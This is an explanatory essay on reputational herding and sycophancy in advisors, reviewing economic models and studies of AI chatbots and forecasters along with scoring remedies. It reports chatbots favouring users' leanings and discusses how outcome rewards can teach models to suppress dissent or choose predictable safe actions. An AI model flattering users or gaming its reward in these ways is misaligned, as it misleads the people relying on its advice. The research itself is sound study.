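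Whether a weak advisor conforms also depends on the form of the answer. Cheng and Reshidi contrast their result with a 2006 model by Gentzkow and Shapiro, in which a news source names one of two states. In that model, as with the investment officer's popular deal, agreeing with the common view is a sign of ability, so a weak source conforms. By contrast, an advisor who gives a numerical estimate imitates a better advisor by being bolder.

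Cheng and Reshidi's model resembles a subscription business, which keeps its customers for as long as they trust its product. Hörner and Onuchic's model resembles side-by-side comparisons, such as those used in RLHF or on websites where visitors vote for one of two chatbots.

Actual RLHF differs from Hörner and Onuchic's model in ways that weaken the case for honesty. Raters in Sharma and colleagues' data tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views, while honesty in the model requires the judge to break ties against such answers. A tie-breaking rule also can't help if rewards depend on the judge's belief about each chatbot instead of her choice. The model also assumes that the chatbots cannot see the judge's hunch. If she mentioned it in her question, the uninformed chatbot could always invent an answer within 25 points of it and never fail her test, so the hunch would help it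 just as the rumour about the manager's estimate helped the economist.

### What agreement does to decisions

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested whether a chatbot that mostly supports a user's first instinct pushes people towards extremes. The experiment had 1,510 American participants, who each did ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, estimating a tax bill and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, for example towards sending the stranger a lot or a little. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide without help, to talk to a chatbot for up to four minutes, or to talk to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the experiment produced about 10,000 conversations.

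The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if that argument favoured the participant's leaning, and 62% of the arguments it raised favoured that leaning. Yet talking to it reduced the gap between the final choices of participants with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations, from about 1.03 without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

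With the more sycophantic instructions, the difference in how often the chatbot raised favourable arguments rose to 58.7 points and the convergence almost disappeared. The remaining reduction of 0.03 was not statistically significant. Sycophancy therefore pushes choices apart, but at ordinary levels the information in the conversation has a larger effect. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some sycophancy and discount it, so only an unusual amount misleads them.

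The experiment compared a sycophantic chatbot with no chatbot, so it cannot show how much an unbiased one would have helped. The conversations were also short and concerned tasks the researchers chose, not the personal problems people often bring to chatbots.

Conlon and Schwardmann then sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but this imbalance showed no upward trend after 2024. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and were 1.5 points less likely to want it again. This seems to conflict with a 2026 study that Cheng and Reshidi cite, in which people trusted and preferred sycophantic models. Both results could be true if people like some agreement but already get as much as they want.

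### Agreeing with the user or with the experts

Reputational herding usually moves an advisor towards a widely shared view, while sycophancy moves it towards the view of the person asking, even if almost no one else holds that view. The investment officer repeated the popular opinion because it would probably prove right. Prendergast's worker has reason to repeat his manager's opinion even if he thinks it is probably wrong, because the manager will judge his work.

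Agreeing with the user and following expert opinion lead to the same answer only when the user holds the common view. Cheng and Reshidi give an example in which one user hints that intermittent fasting is well supported, another hints that it is a fad, and the assistant tells each of them that they are right. An assistant that followed expert opinion would have given both users the same answer, whether or not the experts were correct.

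The habit a model learns should depend on who judges it. Raters who grade answers by how well they match the user's stated view reward sycophancy. If the judge is another language model, the advisor would be rewarded for matching that model's judgments, which may often be close to what most published sources say. This is an inference from Prendergast's argument. Sharma and colleagues' results show that preference models trained on human choices can also favour answers that match the user's view.

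A model could be both sycophantic and prone to herding, and the two effects could cancel out. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 40%, experts say 70% and the user says 10%. A model that gives half the weight to the evidence and a quarter to each of the two opinions will answer 40%, as an honest model would. If the next user says 70%, it will answer 55%. Asking the same question with different user opinions reveals the sycophancy. To detect herding, a researcher must also vary what the model believes the experts think, while keeping the evidence the same.

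## What AI forecasters and advisors do in tests

A thorough test of whether training on outcomes makes an AI advisor conform would compare the same model before and after training. Researchers would give both versions evidence not reflected in the consensus, then vary the consensus while keeping that evidence fixed. The test would also let both versions give safe advice, such as telling a client to do nothing. If training had taught the model to herd, the trained version would move further towards the consensus than its evidence justified.

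None of the studies in this section has all of these features. Some compare a model with its earlier version, some measure how far forecasts are from a market price, and two include something like a safe option.

### Before and after training on outcomes

For forecasts, Afifi and colleagues come closest. They let their model search the web but hid market prices and filtered out anything published after each question's cutoff date. They tested it on 265 questions that resolved after all the training questions and that the market had given between a 10% and 90% chance.

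Training reduced the model's calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The trained model also made fewer searches, 2.25 per question instead of 3.8, partly because it repeated fewer searches that had found nothing useful. Its average Brier penalty was 0.254, slightly better than the 0.256 of Claude Opus 4.5, a much larger model.

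These scores are modest. A forecaster who always said 50% would have had a penalty of 0.25, and the market price's penalty was 0.189. Any forecaster with an average penalty above 0.25 could lower it by moving all its forecasts some way towards 50%. The improved calibration could therefore come partly from more moderate forecasts and partly from better use of evidence.

Better calibration is not enough to establish whether the forecasts moved towards the consensus. If the market price is 70%, a forecast that drops from 95% to 80% moves closer to the price, while one that drops from 70% to 55% moves away from it, even though both become more moderate. Hiding the price raised the Brier penalty by about 0.04 for both the trained and untrained versions, which is weak evidence that training barely changed how much the model relied on the crowd.

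Afifi and colleagues describe two similar experiments. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions and 100,000 synthetic ones. It matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 and halved the calibration error. Jeen and colleagues (2026) found that outcome training raised a larger model's score by 7 points with research notes to read and by 3 points without them. The larger gain with notes suggests that much of what a model learns from outcomes is how to use evidence, which would be hard to explain if it learned mainly to repeat what people expect.

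The direction is clear only when the market price itself counts as the right answer. The small models that Levy trained on prices moved towards the market, as they were rewarded for doing. A measure of their distance from the price fell from 1.66 to 0.42 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from about 1.00 to 0.41 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Even these models, which had learned to predict market prices from news summaries, could give forecasts far from the market price when a summary was wrong. One question asked whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by a certain date. The summary wrongly implied that it had, and a trained model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%. Larger models ended training no closer to the price than smaller ones, and Levy suggests that the short summaries limited them all.

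### A reward that pays for boldness

The largest change after training went in the opposite direction from caution. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, trained two models to forecast how much a share's price would change over periods of one to 126 trading days. The models could look up prices, indicators and news from before the decision date. The researchers then tested them on 396 later tasks:

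| | Forecasts of a gain | Median size of forecast move relative to actual move | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, before | 76% | 0.14 | 24.0 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, after | 55% | 0.79 | 47.0 |
| 30-billion-parameter model, before | 72% | 0.18 | 27.4 |
| 30-billion-parameter model, after | 54% | 0.86 | 54.7 |

Prices rose in 51% of the tasks, so training removed most of the models' optimism. It also made their forecasts about five times as large relative to the actual moves. Guo and colleagues treat the small forecasts as a weakness. They found a milder form of it in three leading models, whose ratios of forecast to actual move ranged from 0.37 to 0.44.

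However, small forecasts can be honest. Suppose a share has a 60% chance of rising 5% and a 40% chance of falling 5%. An honest forecast of its expected return is 1%, a fifth of the size of the actual move. The untrained models' ratios were close to one fifth.

A model trained on the reward in this study should instead learn to forecast a full-sized move in the likelier direction. A forecast scores nothing if it is zero or in the wrong direction. A forecast in the right direction scores more points the closer it is to the size of the actual move. In the example, a forecast of 1% scores 20 points on average and a forecast of 5% scores 60.

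Training also made the 8-billion-parameter model better at identifying which shares would move most. When the researchers multiplied the untrained model's forecasts by the best constant, its score rose only to 31.6, well short of the trained model's 47.0. Most of the improvement in the size of the forecasts came from an earlier stage of training, in which the model imitated worked examples by a teacher model that knew the outcomes. Reinforcement learning on outcomes added less.

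The choice of tasks also favoured bold forecasts, because the researchers kept only tasks where the evidence available at the time supported the move that followed. When they used every candidate task from the last test period, the larger trained model's score fell from 54.2 to 35.2. The smaller trained model scored 25.9, below the 28.3 of a simple rule based on momentum.

### What models add to a consensus

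One way to test forecasters for herding is to check whether their forecasts add information to the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several language-model agents search the news separately and a supervising model resolves their disagreements. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets, the system had a Brier penalty of 0.126, compared with 0.111 for the market price. Combining the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, lowered the penalty to 0.106.

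Blending the system's forecasts with the market price improved on the price alone, so the forecasts either contained useful information that the price did not reflect or corrected a bias in it. Forecasts that were just the price plus random errors would have made the blend less accurate. The result shows that a forecaster weaker than the market can still improve on the market price. But the system could not see prices on these questions, so the result does not show whether its forecasts would have shifted toward the market price if it had.

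Other tests let models see the price, with differing results. On an easier set of questions, the price alone had a penalty of 0.096. Alur and colleagues' system had a penalty of 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, so it used the price without merely copying it. In an earlier test by Karger and colleagues, the best overall model also saw prices but had a penalty of 0.109 on the same kind of question. It would have done better to repeat the price. It departed too much from the consensus, as many human analysts do.

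Language models can also give too much weight to dissenters. Alur and colleagues asked a model to combine ten forecasts of the same event. Its answers were less accurate than a simple average of the forecasts, with a penalty of 0.117 compared with 0.114. Its written reasoning showed that it overweighted unusual opinions, which is the opposite of the error that herding would cause. A supervisor that could run new searches to settle disagreements did better than the average, with a penalty of 0.1125.

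### When dissent is usually wrong but still useful

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models' forecasts with prices on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The models forecast 150 questions at five points in each market's life, without seeing the price. The correlation between the size of a model's errors and the size of the market's ranged from 0.19 to 0.41, while a model that reproduced the price exactly would have had a correlation of 1. A low correlation isn't necessarily good, because a model can differ from the market by being less accurate. Intellect-3, which had the lowest correlation, was also among the least accurate models.

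With web search, all ten models did worse than the market overall, but seven beat it on questions priced between 40% and 60%. Four models beat the market just after trading opened, and none did just before it closed. Early prices may reflect few trades, which would leave more room for a model to improve on them.

Claude Opus 4.5, the most accurate of the ten, differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points in 303 of its 750 forecasts. How often it won these disagreements depended on how sure the market was:

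| Market price | Strong disagreements | Share that the model won |
|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 68 | 81% |
| 30% to 40%, or 60% to 70% | 52 | 65% |
| Below 10% or above 90% | 81 | 20% |

Claude's dissent was informative even in the last row, which seems to favor following the consensus. If the market price is 95% and Claude's forecast is 70%, Claude can be closer to the outcome only if the event doesn't happen. When prices above 90% are accurate, that should occur less than 10% of the time, but it occurred about 20% of the time when Claude strongly disagreed with the price. Such disagreement was therefore a good reason for a user to be less sure of the market's forecast, though not to adopt Claude's instead.

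The investment officer's doubts about the popular deal had the same value. An evaluator who counted only how often Claude beat a confident market would give it a lower score for these disagreements, and a developer who trained on that count would teach it to suppress them. The evidence for their value is thin, though, because it comes from 81 forecasts, some about the same markets at different times, and Lee and colleagues give no margins of error.

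### Telling a model to stay near the experts

A developer can make a model conform by asking it to. In *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models companies' quarterly reports and a summary of professional analysts' forecasts, then asked them to forecast the next quarter's earnings. The models stated their own figure in one version of the task, while in the other they started from the analysts' average and stated only an adjustment.

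Starting from the average raised the share of forecasts within the analysts' range from 41% to 60%. It also increased the average error and made the models beat the most accurate analyst less often, by 7.4 percentage points. They beat the median analyst about as often as before.

Luck partly explains why the models beat the best analyst less often. Among twenty analysts, one will often land very near the right figure by chance, and a forecast close to their average will seldom be nearer, even if it is more accurate than most analysts over many quarters. The larger error is stronger evidence of harm, but it can't have come from the analysts' average alone. A model could have kept that average unchanged, so the models' adjustments must also have contributed.

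In the second version, the models had instructions to keep the adjustment close to zero when the evidence was weak. The experiment involved no training, so it measures how models respond to a cautious instruction. When the models stated their own figures, they went below every analyst in 35% of cases and above every analyst in 24%. Their forecasts averaged near the middle of the analysts' range mainly because the high and low forecasts partly cancelled out.

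### Hesitation and overconfidence

Researchers often report that language models are too cautious with probabilities, keeping them too close to 50%. This caution differs from herding because it can move a forecast away from the consensus, as when the market probability is 95% and the model forecasts 80%.

Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, describe "systematic conservatism" in forecasts on their benchmark, Prophet Arena. The models saw both news and market prices. On a sample of 100 events, most models usually gave lower probabilities than the market to outcomes that happened. GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed fairly close to the market price, while Llama 4 Scout was much more conservative. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes went slightly above the market when the price was between 50% and 60%.

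Looking only at outcomes that happened can make an honest forecaster seem timid. Suppose a market correctly gives half of all events an 80% chance and the other half a 20% chance. Its average price for the events that happen is 68%. A forecaster with no information would honestly say 50% every time and would look 18 points too cautious. The models on Prophet Arena saw the price, so this explains the gap only to the extent that they relied on poorer evidence of their own. A general lean towards "no" would also produce the gap. Checking the outcomes that did not happen would distinguish caution from a lean towards "no", because a cautious model would give those outcomes higher probabilities than the market did, while a model that leaned towards "no" would give them lower ones.

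The selection matters little when the market is almost certain, since nearly all such events happen. Llama 4 Scout's tendency to avoid forecasts near 100% in those cases is therefore better evidence of real conservatism. Conservatism did not visibly hurt the strongest models' accuracy. Across the full set of 1,367 events, GPT-5 had a Brier penalty of 0.184, compared with 0.187 for the market, and was better calibrated.

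Alur and colleagues also found that models hedge. They write that a model may forecast only 60% for an event with an 85% chance, and that a model confident in an outcome may forecast 95% to allow for the unexpected. They corrected for this by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by the square root of three, which turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. This lowered the Brier penalty from 0.114 to 0.108.

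They suspect that training on human preferences causes the hedging, but the correction alone is weak evidence that the individual model hedges. They applied it to an average of ten forecasts, and averages are often too moderate. If two advisors each start from 50% and have independent evidence that justifies 70%, their combined evidence justifies 84%, but their average is still 70%. The correction also improved the forecasts of human superforecasters, people with exceptional records. The best multiplier was 1.72 for them and 2.27 for the AI system, and only that difference might reflect a habit peculiar to AI.

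Other evidence points to overconfidence. In Levy's thesis, events that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 gave a 60% to 70% chance happened only about half the time. A fifth of its forecasts fell in that range. The penalties above 0.25 that Afifi and colleagues found also suggest that forecasts were too extreme for the evidence.

Random error could produce both patterns without any motive. A forecast for a nearly certain event can be too low by much more than it can be too high, so errors look like hesitation. When the odds are close to even, an error in either direction makes the forecast too extreme. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the questions in these studies. Afifi and colleagues left out events that were nearly certain according to the market, which is where the hesitation on Prophet Arena was clearest.

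### Models that make the same mistakes

AI systems now trade on prediction markets, and a market works well only if its traders' errors are reasonably independent. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, tested whether language models meet this condition. They built a market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each starting with $100, bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Each copy saw the current price, chose an answer and stated its confidence. It bet only if its confidence was higher than the price of its answer, and it bet more when the difference was larger.

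The agents' errors had an average correlation of about 0.70. If N agents have errors with correlation ρ, their combined information is worth that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.70 are worth about 1.4, and a thousand are worth hardly any more. The market was right about 68% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent working alone. Its accuracy stayed between 66% and 70% whether it had five agents or forty.

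To find the cause, Begin and colleagues compared saved versions of models from before and after direct preference optimisation. This method trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. They ran each version several times on the same questions:

| Model | Error correlation before | Error correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
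| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 68% | 78% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54% | 59% |

The Princeton comparison shows the largest rise, but its first version was barely better than guessing, and near-random answers have little correlation. The Tulu results are more reliable. The smaller Tulu model was later trained further with reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check, which is the closest thing in the study to outcome training. This raised the correlation between errors only from 0.80 to 0.83, which is within the margin of error, though the errors were already so similar that there was little room for an increase.

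These shared errors are not herding. In the comparison of training stages, each run answered alone and had nothing to copy. The market agents could see a price, but this seems to have made little difference. Correlations were 0.59 to 0.65 between separate runs of the same Llama model and 0.60 to 0.70 between agents in the market.

The correlation partly measures how consistent a model is. A model that gave the same answers on every run would have a correlation of 1 with itself, even if it were right 90% of the time. Preference training makes a model's answers less varied, so repeated runs give less new information. Adding randomness has the opposite effect. When the researchers raised the randomness setting from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy barely changed.

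Agreement among models is also different from agreement with popular opinion. The models became more alike after preference training, but in all three comparisons they also became somewhat more accurate on questions designed to catch people's misconceptions. A model that had learned to repeat what most people believe would probably have done worse on those questions.

Models from different families had an average error correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.68 for runs of the same model, so ten of them would be worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without lowering accuracy. Letting agents argue instead of trade raised accuracy to 74% when nine of the ten were trying to be right. When nine of the ten were told to bet against the truth or argue for the wrong answer,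 accuracy was 44% with arguing and 60% with trading.

Shared errors still make agreement within a panel weaker evidence, much as herding does. They could also spread if similar models largely set a market's price, because a new model trained to match that price would learn their common mistakes.

The results come from two-choice factual questions, and models might share fewer errors when forecasting events. In TimeSeek, the combined forecasts of the two best-matched models came closer to the market's accuracy than the better model's forecasts alone, which suggests that the models' forecasting errors do not fully overlap.

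### Tests with a safe option

Afifi and colleagues' forecaster could avoid risk by not submitting a forecast. It submitted one for 79% of questions before training and for nearly all of them afterwards. The reward favoured submitting, so this increase is expected. But the untrained model may have failed to finish within its ten turns. If so, training made it more competent but no more likely to take risks.

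Share ratings include a more realistic safe option, "hold". Xiao and colleagues trained a trading model with a reward that penalised mistaken "hold" ratings. In a three-month test, it made money on all six shares and funds, with returns of 2.4% to 8.1%. An untrained model of the same family and size lost money on five of the six. A version trained only by imitation lost money on two, and one trained only by reinforcement learning lost money on three.

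Profits are a poor measure of caution because a model that holds too often loses little in a falling market, and one that buys too often does well in a rising one. GPT-4.1 also made money on all six without special training, so discouraging "hold" was not necessary for a profit. A better measure would be how often each version output "hold" when the later price movement justified buying or selling. The three-month test period fell inside the 17 months from which the researchers drew their training data. They excluded the test months, but the model still trained on news and prices from afterwards, which could have helped it.

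Both studies also lack the condition that makes safe advice attractive to people, which is that missed opportunities stay hidden. The outcome became known whatever the model did. Xiao and colleagues used later share prices to decide whether "hold" had been right, so their training could penalize missed opportunities as easily as failed recommendations.

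## Ways of evaluating advisors that reduce the distortions

An organisation that wants bolder or more honest advice can compensate advisors for the reputation they risk, withhold part of their record from evaluators, or score advisors on something other than how able they seem. Each remedy reduces particular distortions, and some remedies make other distortions worse.

### Paying after a failure

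Lukyanov and colleagues find that an organisation can encourage worthwhile risks more cheaply by paying the advisor when a project fails than by paying her when it succeeds. In the earlier example, the organisation wants every project with more than a 50% chance of success. At that threshold, the career wedge makes risky advice worth 0.02γ less to the advisor than safe advice, where γ is the value she places on reputation. A project at the threshold is as likely to succeed as to fail, so either a success bonus or a failure payment of 0.04γ would make up the difference.

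The organisation can't see how confident she is, so it must offer the same terms on every project she recommends. Most of these projects are better than the one at the threshold, and on average they succeed 62.5% of the time. The success bonus therefore costs 0.625 × 0.04γ = 0.025γ per risky recommendation, while the failure payment costs 0.375 × 0.04γ = 0.015γ. Most of the bonus rewards recommendations she would have made anyway. The failure payment goes more often to doubtful projects, which are the ones she needs encouragement to propose. This holds even if she is indifferent to risk.

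A promise to keep the advisor in her job, or not to reduce her responsibilities, has the same effect as a cash payment if she values the promise and believes it. If internal rules limit such protection, the cheapest policy is to offer as much as they allow and add a success bonus only to make up the difference.

Even the cheapest payment should leave her with some caution. Projects just above the threshold are worth almost nothing on average, so the organisation loses very little if she withholds a few of them, while a smaller payment saves money on every failure. In the paper's numerical example, a project gains or loses 10γ and the advisor's own stake is 0.4γ. Without a failure payment, she requires 52.5% confidence. Lowering this to 50% would cost the organisation 0.0075γ per project considered. A payment of about 0.028γ, which lowers the required confidence to 50.8%, is better for the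 organisation. The projects she still withholds would have earned 0.0012γ per project considered, but the smaller payment saves 0.0024γ.

Paying for failure could backfire with an advisor who knows her own ability, because she might already be too bold. The model also leaves out effort, and an advisor protected against failure might investigate less carefully.

Reviewing recommendations before acting on them can replace part of the payment. Suppose a reviewer blocks 4% of the bad projects an advisor recommends and none of the good ones. If outsiders hear of a veto, they think as badly of the advisor as they would after a failure, because both show that she recommended a bad project, so the wedge stays at 0.02γ. If the veto is confidential, outsiders can't tell a vetoed recommendation from safe advice, and the wedge falls to about 0.017γ.

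Keeping vetoes confidential helps only while the advisor is too cautious. Review also makes her bolder, whether or not vetoes are public, because it spares her some of the losses from bad projects she recommends. In the paper's example, once confidential review catches more than about 5% of bad projects, she recommends more projects than the organisation wants, and the organisation would have to start rewarding safe advice.

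A developer can change a model's rewards in the same way. If a model earns 1 for a success and loses 2 for a failure, adding one point after each failure lowers the cutoff from two-thirds to 50%, but so does adding one point after each success. The developer has no reason to prefer the first, because reward points cost no money. A closer equivalent of job protection would be a commitment by developers not to discard a version because its risky recommendations sometimes fail, as long as those it rated at 60% succeed about 60% of the time.

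### What the evaluator should see

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asks when an employer is better off not seeing what an expert did. The answer depends on distinguishing the expert's action from its consequence. In one of his examples, talent helps in only one of two equally likely states. A share trader can illustrate this. A talented trader always recognises a share that is about to rise, but his judgement of one that is about to fall is right only half the time. An untalented trader's judgement is right half the time in both cases. Half of all traders are talented, and no trader knows whether he is.

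Suppose the client sees each trade, learns what the share did, and expects the trader to follow his signal. The trader's reputation then becomes:

| | The share rises | The share falls |
|---|---|---|
| He bought | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| He sold | 0 | 0.50 |

Buying is never worse for the advisor's reputation and is sometimes much better, so he buys regardless of his signal. He is right half the time, and the client learns nothing about his talent. If the client sees only whether he made money, his reputation rises to 0.60 after a profit and falls to 0.40 after a loss. He then does best to follow his signal, which makes him right 62.5% of the time, and the client learns something about his talent.

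This remedy suits people who act on a client's behalf, but it is harder to apply to advisors, because the client has to read the advice. An organisation could let one group use the advice and show only the results to the people who decide on promotions, though that would not help with deals the fund never makes. A model rewarded for profit is already in the better of Prat's two situations, because its reward doesn't depend on whether an able model would have bought.

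Showing an evaluator the consequences of a decision can also do harm. Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that it can make an expert more likely to choose the action that will probably turn out to be correct, which is a mistake when one error does much more harm than the other. This problem applies to the pension fund, which needs a 67% chance of success before it buys.

Evaluators can also control what advisors see. If panel members seal their reports until everyone has answered, they can't copy each other. In the earlier example with a 55% prior, a long panel that reported in turn was wrong about 23% of the time. Three members with sealed reports would all report honestly, and their majority would be wrong 21.6% of the time. With five members, the figure falls to 16.3%. But sealing reports doesn't hide a strong public view, such as the one that led the investment officer to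 conceal her doubts.

Sealed reports also prevent members from learning from each other, and Lukyanov (2026), in *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, looks for a compromise. Two forecasters, who each know their own ability, make a forecast, receive more evidence and forecast again. A forecaster whose new evidence contradicts her first forecast may stand by it to look competent, and hearing that her colleague agreed gives her more reason to do so. Under the paper's conditions, forecasts are most accurate when she learns of some of her colleague's agreements and none of the disagreements.

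Under this policy, a forecaster who hears nothing learns that disagreement is more likely. Suppose two forecasters are each right 70% of the time about an event with even odds, so their first forecasts disagree 42% of the time. If the platform reveals half of the agreements and none of the disagreements, a forecaster who hears nothing should put the chance of disagreement at 59%. She is then less confident in her first forecast and more willing to report the new evidence. The benefit is small. In one example, the best policy produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than full disclosure. When one kind of error is nine times as harmful as the other, revealing nothing can be better than this policy.

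For panels with conflicts of interest, Lukyanov and Salakhov propose publishing how many members lean each way without naming them. They withhold the names because people too readily excuse a report that fits a member's known leaning. They prove that the count is as useful as the names for working out the truth from the panel's reports. Someone who knows that six of ten members lean towards "safe", and that nine reported "safe", can judge how far to discount the result without knowing which six. The auditor must publish the count only after members have filed their reports, and the method fails if outsiders can infer each member's leaning from public affiliations. It also doesn't guarantee honesty, because the panel can still settle into an equilibrium where every member follows her leaning.

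### Checking whether a question had an answer

Experts who have no useful evidence often guess instead of admitting it. In *I Don't Know*, Backus and Little (2020) propose that evaluators check whether the question was answerable, which can get experts to admit they don't know when checking their answers cannot.

A simplified example shows why. Half of all experts are able and half of all questions are answerable. Able experts know the answer to every answerable question, and other experts know none of the answers. Anyone who guesses is right half the time. Unlike the investment officer, these experts know whether they are able.

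Suppose the evaluator checks only whether answers are right. Able experts lack an answer half the time and weak experts always do, so an expert who admits ignorance has a one-third chance of being able. If experts always admitted ignorance, a lucky guess would look like knowledge and raise the guesser's reputation to 1. Guessing would therefore give an average reputation of at least 0.50, compared with 0.33 for admitting ignorance. Even when the evaluator expects everyone to guess, a right answer gives a reputation of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.33, so guessing is still better. An able expert can't distinguish herself from a weak one on an impossible question, because both are equally likely to guess correctly.

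Suppose the evaluator learns whether the question was answerable, but not whether the answer was right. Able experts can safely admit ignorance, because they know that any question they can't answer is unanswerable. Answering such a question would expose them as guessers. Weak experts can't tell which questions are answerable. In equilibrium, able experts always admit ignorance when they can't answer, and weak ones admit it half the time. An expert who admits ignorance has a reputation of 0.67 if the question was unanswerable and 0 if it was answerable.

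The evaluator must be able to tell which questions were answerable, which is often difficult for forecasts. Developers can do this more easily because they can write test questions that leave out necessary information, then reward a model for saying so. They also need to penalise "I don't know" on questions the model could have answered, or it becomes another safe option. The confidence targets described earlier penalise wrong answers, so the evaluator doesn't need to know which questions were answerable, but does need to know which answers were right.

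### What a longer record can do

An advisor's record becomes more informative as it grows, but only if the evaluator interprets it properly. Counting correct reports can make conformity worse. If each deal in a long series has an 80% chance of being good, an officer who always said "good" would be right 80% of the time, as often as the most able honest officers and more often than an average honest officer, who would be right 70% of the time.

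The evaluator can correct for this by measuring the officer's accuracy on good and bad deals separately, then adding the two rates. An officer who always says "good" is right about every good deal and wrong about every bad one. Bad deals are a quarter as common as good ones, so each correct report on a bad deal counts four times as much. After a bad signal, the officer thinks the deal has a 63% chance of being good and a 37% chance of being bad. With one point for a correct "good" and four for a correct "bad", she expects 0.63 points from saying "good" and 1.47 from saying "bad". After a good signal, she expects 0.90 and 0.39. She therefore does best by reporting each signal honestly, even though the popular view is more reliable than she is.

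The method requires the evaluator to judge the advisor by the announced score instead of a general impression of her ability. It also requires finding out how rejected deals would have turned out, so it can't expose excessive caution when those outcomes stay hidden.

In *Will Truth Out?*, Klein and Mylovanov (2017) find that a long enough relationship can by itself give a patient advisor reason to tell the truth, even if she would conform when making only one report. But caring about the future can also make an advisor more cautious, as it did for the AI model whose client would dismiss it after one failure. A long relationship can help only if one failure does not end it. Patience makes no difference to a model rewarded separately for each question.

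### Scoring advice that decides which outcome anyone sees

If the outcome will become known whatever the client does, the client can ask the advisor for a probability and score it with a proper scoring rule, and does not need to judge the advisor's ability. The client can also score a recommendation directly. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) describes a score equal to the value the recommended action would have had, whether or not the client took it. A fund could score recommendations on listed shares this way.

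The client still needs to ask about the right outcomes. An honest forecast of a 63% chance of success is not enough if failure might mean either a small loss or bankruptcy. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* points out that combining these failures into one outcome can lead to a different decision than forecasting them separately, but listing every detail can make a forecast too long to use.

Scoring is harder when the advice determines which outcome people observe. In the earlier example, an advisor who believed deal A had a 50% chance of success and deal B a 10% chance could cut her expected Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.09 by saying 5% for A, so that the fund would buy B instead. Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that prediction markets for decisions should cancel the bets on actions nobody took. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that canceling these bets doesn't ensure honest forecasts.

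Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how to restore honesty. The client gives every action some chance of being chosen, then divides the score by the chance that the chosen action had. Suppose the fund buys the deal with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other deal 10% of the time. If the advisor is honest, her expected penalty is

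0.9 × (0.25 / 0.9) + 0.1 × (0.09 / 0.1) = 0.34.

If she says 5% for A, the fund usually buys B. But when it buys A, it divides her penalty by 0.1, and her expected penalty rises to

0.1 × (0.4525 / 0.1) + 0.9 × (0.09 / 0.9) ≈ 0.54.

The division exactly cancels the effect of her influence over which deal the fund buys, so her expected penalty is the same as if the fund scored both forecasts every time. Chen and colleagues compare the client to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question if any of them might be marked and the ones less likely to be marked count for more.

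The client must sometimes take an action it believes is worse. If each deal gains or loses $10 million, A breaks even on average and B loses $8 million, so a 10% chance of buying B costs an average of $800,000 per decision. Reducing the chance to 1% lowers the cost to $80,000, but the advisor's penalty for B is then multiplied by 100, so her total score depends heavily on rare random choices. Randomly taking a seemingly worse action would be unacceptable for many medical decisions, but it could work for small, frequent decisions.

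Randomising can also help a learning system. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) used scores of this kind to train simulated agents that each had part of the information needed for a decision. The agents learned as efficiently as a single agent with all the information. Occasional random choices also give a learner new evidence about options it would otherwise abandon, which weakens the hot stove effect.

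Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study a client who always follows the advisor's recommendation and refuses to randomise. If the client also asked for a forecast of the recommended action's outcome and used the Brier score to reward its accuracy, the advisor would have a reason to recommend whatever is easiest to predict, such as an action that is certain to turn out badly. An AI model rewarded in this way could likewise have a reason to favour safe actions with predictable results, even with no reputation to protect.

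They prove that such a client can reward only a good recommendation and an honest estimate of its average value. The schemes that do this in effect sell the advisor shares in the project at rising prices. Suppose each share pays $1 for every $1 million the project earns, and costs her $1 for every $1 million it loses. If the nth share costs about $n, an advisor who expects the project to earn $7 million will buy about seven shares, which reveals her estimate. If shares can be divided into small fractions, her expected profit is half of seven squared, or $24.50. A project worth $4 million would bring her only $8, so she recommends the better one. With several advisors, the client must not let any of them bet against the project, because they could then profit from giving bad advice.

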